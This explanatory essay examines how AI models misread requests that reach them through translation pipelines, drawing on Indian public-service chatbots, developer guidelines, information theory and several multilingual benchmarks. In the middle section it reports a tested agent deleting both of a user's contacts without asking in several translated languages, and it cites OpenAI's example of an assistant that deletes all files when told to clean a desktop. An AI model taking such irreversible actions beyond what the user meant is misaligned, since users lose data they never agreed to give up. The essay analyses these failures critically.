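# Following Intent or Following Words When Users Reach an AI Model Through Translation

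## What is translation-mediated use, and how does following the words differ from following the intent?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Many products built on them can also run searches, fill in forms or change files. Use of a language model is translation-mediated when something converts the user's request into another language, usually English, before or while the model acts on it. Whatever does the converting is called the translation layer, and it may be a separate program or a process inside a multilingual model.

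People use models this way when the information they need is in a language they do not speak. In India, for example, English is the language of government and business, but only 11% of the country's 1.4 billion people speak it, according to *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access to government*, a Microsoft feature about a chatbot called Jugalbandi. Some government documents are also available in Hindi, which 57% speak. Many of the rest have had to go to the local service centre and wait in line to find out about a pension or a scholarship.

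Software can replace the trip, but the model may then do exactly what the English text says and still fail the person who asked, because the translation dropped part of the request, added to it or changed it. The model may also fail when the translation is perfect, by taking the words too literally or reading too much into them. Both failures look the same to the user, who sees only a wrong answer.

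### One request, stage by stage

Vandna, an 18-year-old student in the farming village of Biwan in Haryana, was one of the people who tested Jugalbandi. She typed a question in Hindi, asking what kind of scholarships were available for her, and added her subjects: political science, Hindi and history. Had she spoken the question, it would have gone through these stages, in the order Microsoft gives:

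1. She sends a voice message to a number on WhatsApp, the messaging service.
2. A speech recognition model turns the recording into Hindi text. The model comes from AI4Bharat, a language-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.
3. A translation model turns the Hindi text into English. AI4Bharat trained this one too, for Bhashini, the Indian government's programme of public language technology.
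4. One of OpenAI's GPT models, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, takes the English text and retrieves information on the relevant government scheme.
5. A translation model turns the answer into Hindi.
6. A text-to-speech model turns the Hindi text into audio, and WhatsApp delivers it.

A series of separate components like this is called a translation pipeline, or cascade. Each component works only from the output of the one before it. If the speech recogniser transcribes "political science" as some other course, the translator has no recording to check, so it accurately translates the wrong course name. The GPT model then looks up scholarships for that course, and Vandna gets an answer in fluent Hindi with no sign of the error at the second stage.

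Pratyush Kumar, one of the leaders of AI4Bharat, told Microsoft that the models sometimes make errors and that people need to try them out and flag what goes wrong. Users can only flag errors they notice. Vandna, who went on to apply for a scholarship that April, would have noticed an answer about engineering scholarships, but she would have had little chance of noticing that a scheme was missing or that an eligibility rule was meant for a slightly different group of applicants.

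Villagers in Biwan first tried this version of Jugalbandi in early April 2023, and Telangana Today reported its launch on 24 May in *Microsoft and IIT-Madras create AI chatbot, helps farmers access govt assistance* (2023). It then covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes. The name survives in a tool that developers can adapt to other subjects and languages, listed in IRCAI's directory as *Jugalbandi Manager*. Bhashini has also continued, and India's Press Information Bureau lists among its uses a multilingual voice chatbot for the 2025 Maha Kumbh, the Hindu pilgrimage festival.

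MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot for farmers in the state of Maharashtra, is a comparable service running in 2026. Farmers ask questions by voice or text in their own language. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the system translates the question if needed, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and returns a short answer fitted to the farmer's village or district. It passed three million downloads within a few months. The planned next step is for MahaVISTAAR to help with tasks such as filling in forms for government payments, where a mistranslation would be more serious because a wrong form is harder for a farmer to withdraw than a strange answer is to ignore.

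India's national government is building a larger-scale system, Bharat-VISTAAR, a voice-first, multilingual platform for agriculture that it announced with its 2026 budget, according to NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. The platform's voice assistant was available to farmers by October, according to Indian Cooperative's *‘Bharati AI’ Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026).

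### Who sees which text

A voice service in a local language can use direct prompting, which means giving a multilingual model the request in the user's own language without translating it. *KrishokBondhu* (2025), a telephone advisory system for Bengali-speaking farmers, appears to work this way. Its introduction lists Bengali speech recognition, a search over agricultural documents, a small Google model called Gemma and Bengali speech synthesis, but no translator.

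The line between the two designs is less clean than it sounds. Some developers use pre-translation, turning all or only part of a prompt into English before the model sees it. MahaVISTAAR's "if needed" suggests that one service may translate for some farmers and not for others. And direct prompting does not guarantee that English stays out of the process, since researchers have found signs that some multilingual models do part of their work in representations close to English. Still, the designs differ plainly in who has access to what:

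| | The user's own words | The English request | The answer as the user gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | No, or cannot read it | Yes |
| Model in a pipeline | No | Yes | No |
| Model under direct prompting | Yes | There is none | Yes |
| Developer of the service | Only in stored records | Only in stored records | Only in stored records |

In a translation pipeline, only the user knows what she meant, and she cannot check whether the English conveys it. The model receives only the English, so unless the developer adds a note, a translated request looks just like one that an English speaker typed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, acknowledges more generally that when an outside developer builds an application on one of the models, the assistant "has no way of knowing" whether a separate end user exists, or how the messages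 it handles relate to what that person does or sees.

The developer could compare the two texts, but probably not in time. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, notes that businesses deploying Claude often do not monitor conversations as they happen.

Translating in both directions can hide an error. Suppose the translator turns the student's Hindi word for a grant into "loan", then turns "loan" in the model's answer back into the same Hindi word. The student sees her own word for a grant, so she has no reason to suspect that the model wrote about debt.

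### The words, the request and the goal

Even without a translator, a message has more than one layer. A woman might ask a chatbot, "Is there a bus to the hospital on Sunday?" Her words form a yes-or-no question, but she is requesting the bus number and times. Her goal is to see her mother, who is a patient there, during visiting hours.

Literal compliance means doing what the received words say, whether or not the user meant that. Here it produces the answer "Yes", which is true but nearly useless. Intent recognition means working out what the user wants from the words and the context. When it succeeds, she gets the bus number and the times, and perhaps is also told that the last bus back leaves before visiting hours end.

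A model that tries to recognize intent can guess wrong. It might take the word "hospital" as a sign that she is ill and send advice on urgent care, or book her an appointment if it can act on her behalf. That is arguably worse than answering "Yes", because she can follow a "Yes" with a second question, but she would have to find out about the booking and then undo it. So a model that always looks for a purpose behind the words is no safer than one that sticks to the text. Someone who asks for a summary of exactly 50 words, or tells an assistant to delete one named file, usually wants just that.

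Translation opens another gap, between the words the user said and the words the model received. Say the woman asks about a bus to the hospital, but her question arrives as "Is there a bus *from* the hospital on Sunday?" A model that answers with a full timetable for the wrong direction has read the request sensibly and been as helpful as the English allowed. The model might still infer what she meant if she had mentioned earlier that she lives in a village outside town and wants to visit her mother. But the context a model needs to catch a translation error has gone through the same translator. A more capable model will make better use of the clues that survive, but it can't use the ones the translator removed.

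### What developers ask of their models

The large AI companies say in writing that they do not want literal compliance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists several things that Claude should attend to in order to be helpful. The first is what the user is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". It gives an example of each mistake. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal.

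They distinguish the immediate request from the user's final goals and from unstated standards the answer should meet, such as staying in the programming language the user is already using. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Asking needless questions on simple tasks is also a fault.

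The "happy" example shows how a model can meet this standard and still be of no use to someone who reaches it through a translation pipeline. A Hindi speaker wants alternatives to *khush*, the ordinary Hindi word for happy. The translator turns the request into "a word that means happy", and the model sensibly offers "glad", "cheerful" and "joyful". The translator could then turn one or more of these back into *khush*. The model interpreted the English well, but it couldn't tell from the English that the user wanted a set of Hindi words.

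OpenAI's matching passage, "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", tells the assistant to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent" (Model Spec, version of 27 October 2025). OpenAI sets a firmer limit than Anthropic on going beyond the instructions. The assistant should never pursue goals on its own "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". For instance, it may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague but must not message the colleague itself. If the intent is unclear, it should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. Where it can take actions, it should lean towards caution and limit the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. OpenAI has since revised the document, and *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles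 for users under 18 that December.

OpenAI also lists misunderstanding a task under "Misaligned goals", with the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, defines intent alignment as an AI *trying* to do what its operator wants, so an assistant that misunderstands a task can still be intent-aligned.

Neither company's passage on interpreting requests mentions translated input. Anthropic's closest example is a business that tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user who then writes in French. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether the business meant to require English, or only meant to require formality and didn't think of French speakers. If the context doesn't make this clear, Claude might respond formally in both languages. Claude has reason to consider the question because it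 can see that the user wrote in French. If a translation layer turned the message into English first, Claude would no longer have that reason.

The closest case OpenAI discusses is a user who forgets a "not". OpenAI says this calls for special care, as do instructions of unclear origin, and wants the assistant to ask for confirmation before doing anything potentially costly. A translator that drops a "not" leaves the model with the same text as a user who forgot one, so the rule should cover both. But the rule depends on the assistant seeing that something looks wrong. If a farmer asks a service not to cancel his pension application and the model receives "cancel my pension application", the English reads as an ordinary request.

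## What does a translation remove from an instruction, and what does it add?

Information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, sets an exact limit on what a model can recover after a translator drops something, such as the "not" in the farmer's pension request.

### The limit on what a model can know

Let M stand for what the user means, S for the text she writes, T for the translation and A for what the model does. In the simplest pipeline these form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before it:

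M → S → T → A

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information I(M; T) is the average number of bits by which reading T reduces the uncertainty about M. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no later step in such a chain can add information about M:

I(M; A) ≤ I(M; T) ≤ I(M; S)

The model's action can carry no more information about the user's intent than the translation does. The model may still do the right thing by luck, or because nearly everyone who writes to the service wants the same thing. The specification loss is the information about the user's intent that disappeared in translation. It equals I(M; S) − I(M; T), where M is the user's intent, S is the original instruction, and T is the translation.

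A translation loses nothing of the user's intent when someone who has read it would learn nothing more about that intent from the original. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same condition to speech. If a transcript contains everything in the recording that is relevant to the task, a model that takes in audio should give the same answers as a pipeline that works from the transcript, including the same wrong ones, provided both use the same underlying language model. The condition fails when the task depends on tone of voice.

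All this assumes that the model gets information about the user's intent only through the translator. If the model also has context C, such as the user's location or past orders, the limit rises to I(M; T, C). MahaVISTAAR, the Maharashtra service that tailors its answers to a farmer's village or district, presumably doesn't need the translator to get the location right. If the translator has read the whole conversation, T can also contain more information about the user's intent than the latest message alone.

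### Why translating can still help

Developers sometimes translate a prompt for a model that accepts the original, even though translation can only lose information in Shannon's sense. Shannon's measure counts what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract. A model has limited computing power, so it may extract more from the translation than from the original.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. Given unlimited computation, an eavesdropper could decrypt them, so the encrypted text holds as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text. Any real eavesdropper would much rather have the plain text. Their measure of usable information takes three steps, given here for a reader trying to work out M from a text X:

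1. Fix a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes in a text x and assigns a probability f[x](m) to each possible meaning m. The reader must also be free to ignore the text.
2. Find the rule in V with the lowest average surprise, where surprise is −log₂ f[x](m) for the meaning that turns out to be right. This lowest average is Hᵥ(M | X). Do the same for a reader with no text at all, which gives Hᵥ(M | ∅).
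3. Subtract: Iᵥ(X → M) = Hᵥ(M | ∅) − Hᵥ(M | X).

If V contains every possible rule, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase the measure, and decryption raises it from about zero to a substantial amount. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says, more carefully, that the inequality still holds because processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

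A model that reads English much better than Marathi is in a milder version of the eavesdropper's position. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a Marathi request contains 10 bits of information about what the farmer wants, and the model can use 6 of them. An English translation keeps 9 bits, and the model can use 8.5 of those. The model gains 2.5 usable bits even though the translation lost one. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would be right to translate.

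The translator might destroy the bit that carries the "not", and counting bits doesn't measure how much each one matters to the farmer. The translator also helps only if the model is weak in Marathi. Once the model can use more than 8.5 bits of the original, the same translator makes things worse.

### One contact or two

Take the request "Delete my contact from the US", from a user whose address book has two such contacts. Suppose that people in this position mean one contact 80% of the time and both contacts 20% of the time. Before reading how the request is worded, an assistant's uncertainty about the number is

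−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

The singular "contact" in English removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the user meant one contact or both, because a user who meant both would have written "contacts". Mandarin nouns don't have to show number, so that uncertainty returns if the translator renders the request in ordinary Mandarin without adding a word for "one".

The English reader still doesn't know which of the two contacts the user means. If both are equally likely, the reader is missing one more bit of information. But the reader can see that something is wrong, because the user mentioned one contact and the address book has two.

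In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this request on an AI agent, a model that can use tools and take actions. They machine-translated a set of English agent tasks into ten languages, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the contact task three times in each language. In English it noticed the mismatch every time, asked the user to clarify and deleted nothing. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian it failed every time, deleting both contacts without asking. In Spanish, which has articles and marks number, it passed twice. In the third Spanish run, its search found only one of the two contacts, so it had no mismatch to notice.

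The evidence comes from one task with three runs per language, but all nine runs failed, which is hard to attribute to chance. The linguists who examined the runs concluded that without an article or a required plural, "my contact" reads as a general set, and they classed the failure as a translation defect.

That label seems too generous to the agent. On the assumed figures, a reader of the Mandarin has about 1.5 bits of uncertainty, made up of 0.72 bits about how many contacts the user means and, in the 80% of cases where the user means only one, another bit about which. A reader of the English singular has one bit. Deleting both contacts would also be wrong four times out of five. So the agent had more reason to ask in Mandarin than in English. The translation removed the visible contradiction that prompted the question in English, but the agent could have asked without it. A better translator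 probably wouldn't have helped, since a Mandarin speaker might well type the same sentence.

### Details the user never gave

Meta's translator worked from English into other languages. A service like Jugalbandi translates users' requests into English, so the translator may have to add a detail the user left out. If a Mandarin speaker asks the assistant to delete her US contacts in a sentence that doesn't specify whether she means one or several, the translator has to choose between "contact" and "contacts".

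In his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, the linguist Roman Jakobson wrote that languages "differ essentially in what they must convey", not in what they may convey. One of his examples resembles the contact case. Anyone translating into English from a language without grammatical number has to pick "brother" or "brothers", or write something like "She has either one or more than one brother."

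A detail of this kind is an added commitment: the user left it open, and the translator had to fill it in because the target language requires it. Suppose the translator always writes "contact". It will be right 80% of the time. In Shannon's terms the singular carries no information about the number, because it would be there whatever the user meant, so the true uncertainty is still 0.72 bits. The model, however, can't distinguish a singular that the translator guessed from one that a user chose. If it gives the singular reading a probability of 99%, its average surprise is

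−0.8 log₂ 0.99 − 0.2 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 1.34 bits

A model that ignored the noun's ending and relied on the 80/20 split would do better, at 0.72. A translation that adds information the original didn't specify can therefore be worse than one that leaves information out.

The harm depends on whether the translator chooses the singular or the plural. With "contact", an agent that behaves as Claude did in English finds two matches and asks which one the user means, so the user has to send one more message. With "contacts", it has no reason to ask and deletes both. The singular is the safer guess here, but not always. If a landlord asks an assistant to warn his tenants that the water will be off, a singular could leave some of them without a warning.

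A single translation can both add and remove information. Jakobson points out that to translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman. The Russian sentence doesn't show whether the English said "a worker" or "the worker". Jakobson thought that translating an isolated sentence back and forth between the two languages could empty it of its original content. He added that less is lost when there is more context, but a one-line voice message to a chatbot has very little.

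Jakobson thought accurate translation was still possible. When a language lacks a grammatical form, a translator can add words, such as "two brothers" for the Old Russian dual. Similarly, "my contact or contacts in the US" would leave the number unspecified, as it was in the Mandarin speaker's request. The phrase is clumsy, so a system trained to produce natural English probably won't use it unless a developer asks for it.

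### What kinds of detail go missing

Like number, definiteness (the difference between "a" and "the") can change in translation. Suppose a Russian-speaking builder tells an assistant to call the worker, meaning the one he mentioned that morning. Russian has no articles, so the English may come out as "Call a worker", and the assistant looks for someone new to hire.

Translation can also drop small words that show direction. One of the Meta tasks asks for the cities the user "booked a cab to" this month. The Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian versions lost the "to", and the agent's answer included a city where the user had only been picked up.

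Another task asks for calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". In all four translations the linguists examined, "titles" became a word for a job title or rank. In the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions, the agent searched by job title and found nothing. In the Indonesian version, it worked out that the user must mean event titles, and passed. The calendar provided context that didn't depend on the mistranslated word, so the agent could recover the original meaning.

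A translation can change an instruction's reference, meaning who or what a word points to. Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator working into English has to pick one, and in a message about a brother and sister it may pick the wrong person. The English can also leave the person out, as when an instruction to tell Priya that Meena will pay becomes "Tell Priya that someone will pay".

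Translation can remove register, the level of formality. Suppose a German tenant asks for help with a letter in which she addresses her landlady as *Sie*, the formal "you". English has only one "you", so the English version doesn't show the model which form she used. When the letter is translated back into German, the translator has to choose a form, and if it chooses *du*, the tenant will sound as if she is writing to a close friend or a child.

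Literal strings are names, codes and other text that a translation should leave unchanged. If a Spanish speaker asks an agent to delete the folder *Fotos* and the English translation calls it "Photos", the agent will either find nothing or delete a different folder. Caciolai and colleagues told their translator to leave names, IDs, email addresses and file names alone, but still found a few strings that it had wrongly translated.

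A better translator can avoid some of these losses, because the source text makes clear what "to" and "titles" mean and what the folder is called. But even a perfect translator can't tell from the text alone how many contacts the Mandarin speaker has in mind, or whether the person in the Hindi message is a man or a woman. The translator then needs context, a question to the user or clumsy English that leaves the detail open.

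### Measuring the loss with round trips

A judge has to read both languages well to check directly how much meaning a translation has lost, and automated judges are least reliable in the languages where translation is weakest. Two research groups in 2026 avoided this problem by using round trips, in which a model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English texts.

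*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests how well meaning survives when a model translates 100 short English passages, most of them single sentences, into 29 other languages and back. The same model translates in both directions, but the return translation is a separate request, so the model can't see the original. Three small language models then score the result from 1 to 5 against a written statement of the meaning that should survive. On a sample of 300 round trips, the average of the three scores correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional linguists.

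The passages are sorted by what is likely to go wrong in translation. In "The composer scored the film in under three weeks", for example, "scored" has to keep its musical sense. Another sentence gives fourteen claimants a one-fortieth share each, and the translation has to preserve all the figures. Six plain sentences serve as controls.

The researchers tested 53 models in 82 configurations and reported results for the hardest 50 passages on a scale from 0 to 1. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, scored 0.82 and the worst 0.40. Scores differed even more by language, with German averaging 0.88 across all models and Fijian 0.29. A language's score closely followed its share of the web text that developers commonly train on. Maltese was an exception, scoring 0.74 with very little web text, perhaps because the European Union produces so many official translations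 into it. The average for low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the oldest and newest models, and the best recent models reach about 0.74.

The type of loss matters more here than the averages. While looking for harder material, Burkert and colleagues tried 133 new passages and found that strong models now handle numbers, dates and idioms almost perfectly. The most consistent failure was losing track of who did what. A sentence like "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". That may not matter much in a news summary, but an agent that has to act on the sentence needs to know who the people are. The lowest-scoring categories were unstated meaning (0.62) and passages that rely on irony, hedging or indirect speech (0.63), compared with 0.79 for the controls.

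Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, set a harsher test by translating 200 texts through eight chains of four languages each, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. A single judge model deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text passed with a score of 80 or more.

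On average, 53% of the texts passed. The pass rate was highest for sentences testing basic meaning, at 62%, and lowest for informal writing, at 31%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages and 59% on the African and South American chains, where no other model got above 32%. Because these chains translate five times and an ordinary pipeline translates twice, the figures are better evidence of which models and kinds of text are fragile than of how often a real service fails. In a simpler test with single-language round trips, scores correlated at 0.94 with users' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. That is encouraging, but it is based on six model configurations.

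The groups disagree about whether it helps to let a model reason before it translates. Burkert and colleagues found an improvement in all 27 of their comparisons. Skorobogat and colleagues report that reasoning often hurts, especially on informal text, although in their own informal-text comparisons the reasoning version did worse in four of seven pairs and better in three. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Burkert's judges had instructions to ignore changes of register, and the informal texts partly test whether a translation preserves register.

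A more basic weakness of round trips is that errors can cancel out. The student in the earlier example, whose "grant" became "loan" and then "grant" again, would get a perfect score. Added commitments can cancel in the same way. A model translating "I hired a worker" into Russian has to make the worker a man or a woman, but that choice disappears when it translates the sentence back into English. Round trips can also hide the loss of grammatical number. When a model translates "my contact" into Mandarin, the number disappears, but the English still matches if the model guesses the singular on the way back.

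Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cancel out, and that readers can't tell from a bad score which of the two translations went wrong. They also left out sentences that are ambiguous on purpose, because a round trip forces the model to choose one meaning. That excludes requests in which the user deliberately leaves something open.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the old objections to round-trip testing largely don't apply to modern models, because strong models tend to translate awkward text back faithfully instead of repairing it. They tested this on a separate set of idioms, ambiguous words and similar difficulties, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. But the separate test also used round trips, so agreement between the two can't show that the intermediate translations were right. They accept that the final text can be correct even when the intermediate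 translation has the wrong level of formality.

Both studies also start and finish in English, and neither group's judges read the intermediate translation. When a Hindi speaker uses a pipeline, the exchange starts and finishes in Hindi, and the model acts on the intermediate translation.

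## Why can a faithful translation change what a request is for?

A model can misread a request even when the translation keeps the numbers, the names and who did what, because people often don't say outright what they want. Linguists separate the content of an utterance from its pragmatic force, which is what the speaker is using it to do, such as ask, order, hint or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which from the words alone could be a prediction or an order.

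Listeners work out what a speaker is using a sentence to do from the situation and the habits of the language. When a model reads only the English translation of a Hindi sentence, it may interpret the sentence by English habits instead of Hindi ones.

### A question and a remark that are both requests

Suppose a user wants her AI assistant to email Ravi the sales report. She might write "Can you send Ravi the report?" or "Ravi still doesn't have the report." Neither is phrased as an instruction. A literal reader would answer the question with "Yes, I can" and the remark with "Thanks for letting me know."

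The philosopher John Searle explained in 1975 how such a question can work as a request. Notes from the University of Mosul (2025) list his four conditions for a request, where S is the speaker, H the hearer and A the action:

- **Preparatory:** H is able to do A.
- **Sincerity:** S wants H to do A.
- **Propositional content:** S speaks of a future act A by H.
- **Essential:** the utterance counts as an attempt to get H to do A.

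Speakers can make a request indirectly by bringing up one of the first three conditions. "Can you send it?" asks about ability, "I'd like you to send it" states a wish, and "Will you send it?" asks about the future act. When a user asks "Can you send it?", the assistant can reason that she already knows it can send email, so she has little reason to ask. Since ability is a condition for a request, she is probably asking the assistant to send it.

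The remark about Ravi doesn't mention the assistant, so understanding it takes a more general inference, which the philosopher Paul Grice described in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice held that people in a conversation expect each other to be cooperative, which means being truthful, relevant and clear, and saying as much as is needed. If a remark would be pointless when taken literally, the listener looks for a further meaning that would give it a point, which Grice called an implicature. Telling an email assistant that Ravi doesn't have the report makes sense if the user wants the assistant to send it to him. Ruytenbeek points out in *Indirect Speech Acts* that Searle's account draws on the same idea.

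A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. For example, the user could add "but don't send it until I've checked the figures." So an assistant has good grounds to send the report after the question, but after the remark it might do better to offer to send it.

### Which forms count as requests

English speakers don't normally go through Searle's steps when they hear "Can you...?", because it is a stock way of making a request. Searle noticed that such forms don't always work as requests when translated. He reported that the Czech equivalent of "Can you hand me that book?", for example, would sound very odd as a request.

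Blum-Kulka and Olshtain (1984), in *Requests and apologies*, set out a way to compare languages on this point. Their project covered eight languages and varieties, including Hebrew, Russian, German and three kinds of English. Students read short dialogues with a line missing and wrote what they would say, for instance to get a flatmate to clean the kitchen. The researchers then sorted the requests by how direct they were, on a scale with three main levels:

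| Level | Example | How the listener knows it is a request |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Clean up the kitchen." | From the wording |
| Conventionally indirect | "Could you clean up the kitchen?" | From a convention of the language |
| Hint | "The kitchen is a mess." | From the situation |

The conventions in the middle row vary between languages. "How about cleaning up?" is a standard English suggestion, but the same words in another language may be a puzzling question. A word-for-word translation can therefore turn a conventional request into a hint, so the model has to infer what the user wants even though the user asked in a normal way.

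The 1984 article described work in progress and gave examples rather than full results. The project's comparison of five languages, published in 1989, found that speakers of Argentinian Spanish made direct requests most often and speakers of Australian English least often. Bare commands are probably the easiest requests to translate safely, so users who ask politely, in whatever way is routine in their own language, may be most at risk.

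### Errors of form and errors of expectation

Jenny Thomas's *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure* (1983) distinguishes two ways a listener can misjudge what a speaker is doing. A pragmalinguistic failure occurs when a phrase has one force in the speaker's language and its translation has another. A sociopragmatic failure occurs when the two people have different expectations about what is polite, intrusive or normal to say. Thomas didn't think the boundary was sharp, but the distinction affects what a model would need to know.

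As an example of an error of form, suppose an assistant organising a dinner asks each guest whether they are coming. One replies in Hindi, "dekhte hain, try karungi", which the translator correctly renders as "Let's see, I'll try." *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hindi speakers recognise this as a polite refusal, but that the models tested predicted the speaker would attend. A literal reader would add her to the guest list, while an intent reader who knows the Hindi convention would mark her as probably not coming and check with her if the restaurant needed a final number. The refusal is harder to recognise for a model that sees only the English, because an English speaker who wrote "I'll try" might well turn up.

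An error of expectation can occur when a Punjabi-speaking aunt asks an assistant to write to her nephew in English and mention that he looks thin. The words mean the same in both languages, but Singh and colleagues explain that in Punjabi families such a comment from an elder is a conventional way of showing care. An assistant that reads her literally writes "You look thin", which may hurt a nephew who grew up elsewhere, while one that reads for intent writes that she is worried about him and hopes he is eating properly. To infer that intent, the model has to know who is speaking to whom as well as how the phrase is used in Punjabi. Whether the translator should make such changes itself is a separate question.

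Thomas also observed that listeners make allowances for a foreigner's bad grammar but tend to take a pragmatic mistake as rudeness. Machine translation may make this worse, because its fluent English removes the signs that would have led the reader to make allowances.

### What the benchmarks found

Singh and colleagues wrote 578 test items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, most with some English mixed in. They used Latin letters, as people often do when typing these languages. In one item, a customer in a clothes shop asks for *beech wala*, "the middle one". A Hindi speaker would understand this as the suit with the middle price, 5,000 rupees, but models chose one at 3,000. "The middle one" is a faithful translation, but a shopping agent relying on it could still order the wrong suit.

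The five models ranged from Llama 3 8B to Command A, with 111 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that give a rough measure of a model's size. Each model did three kinds of task:

- choose the best of four interpretations;
- decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither;
- translate an utterance into English.

The models' wrong answers tended towards literal compliance. On multiple-choice questions with a clearly literal wrong option, the models chose that option in 59.1% of their errors, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second task, when the right answer was "contradicts", they said "follows" 53.8% of the time and "contradicts" 23.1% of the time.

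Some of the marking is disputable. In one item a father says he has told his son "100 times" not to play ball indoors, and the models must judge whether he has said it exactly 99 times before. The official answer is "contradicts", though "neither" seems defensible. Singh and colleagues also write that all five models took the aunt's comment about looking thin as mockery, but their detailed results show that one did and the other four answered "neither". They give no human scores to show how often native speakers agree with the official answers.

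The translation task is closest to what happens in a pipeline. Good scores for understanding didn't guarantee good translations. Sarvam, a 105-billion-parameter model with special training in Indian languages, got about 80% of the Malayalam multiple-choice questions right but had the worst Malayalam translation scores of the five models. COMET, a program that scores a translation by comparing it with a human one, didn't always catch reversed instructions. A Malayalam speaker at a station said not to come to where he was, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B translated this as "Come here". The translation got 0.78 from COMET, well above the model's Malayalam average of about 0.6, but only 1 out of 5 from a native speaker. COMET's scores agreed well with human ratings overall, so a developer might trust them and miss this kind of error.

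Stronger models are better at reading hints, at least in languages with plenty of training text. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin. They adapted most of the English items for Mandarin speakers, changing names, idioms and cultural references where a literal translation would have been awkward. The items included 20 short stories per language about indirect speech, each with four answer options. On these, the models averaged 87% in English and 81% in Mandarin. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% in English and 100% in Mandarin. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 88% in English but 37% in Mandarin, so skill at reading hints in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

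Every model did worse on harder items taken from sitcom dialogue than on purpose-written items of the same kinds. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the sitcom items. Gemini beat their average in five of the six comparisons, which covered humour, irony and implied meaning in two languages, and fell about one point short in the sixth. The models as a group made more literal errors than the people did. On irony in Mandarin, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of the people's, though the people made only 20 errors on those items, three of them literal.

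Gemini's results suggest that not all language models are limited to literal readings, but many services run on smaller models. KrishokBondhu, the telephone service for Bengali-speaking farmers, uses one from Google's Gemma family. Cao and colleagues separately tested a small Gemma 4 model, which got 52% of the indirect-speech stories right in English and 68% in Mandarin.

### From four options to an open message

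In a multiple-choice test, someone has already written down the intended meaning and put it in front of the model. A deployed model gets only "Ravi still doesn't have the report" and must first notice that this might be more than a piece of news. Its chance of success is roughly

P(recovers the intent) = P(notices another meaning) × P(picks the right one, having noticed)

A multiple-choice score mostly measures the last factor. If a model notices only half the time, and then picks correctly 95% of the time (both figures are invented), it recovers the intent in about 48% of cases. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their format may not show whether models can recover a meaning independently.

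The Indian-language results suggest that the options help. Every model scored higher on multiple choice than on the second task in every language. On Hindi requests, refusals and similar speech acts, four of the five models got every multiple-choice question right and the fifth got 90%, but their scores on the second task ranged from 45% to 73%. Not all of that gap comes from a failure to notice, because the two tasks used different items, the second had many statements designed to catch literal readers, and, judging by the scores, each task had only about ten Hindi questions.

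Another reason these scores probably overstate how well a translation pipeline would perform is that the models read the Hindi or Mandarin themselves, so they could draw on what they knew about how its speakers hint and refuse. A model in a pipeline gets "Let's see, I'll try", perhaps with no sign that it was translated from Hindi. Neither group tested whether a model could work out the intended meaning from a translation alone.

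Real conversations are also easier than the tests in some respects. A chatbot doesn't have to avoid wrong options written to mislead it, and it can cover two readings in one answer or ask which one the user meant. It is unknown how often ordinary users send messages like the test items. If the literal option is always wrong in a test, a model that looks for a hidden meaning in everything will never choose it.

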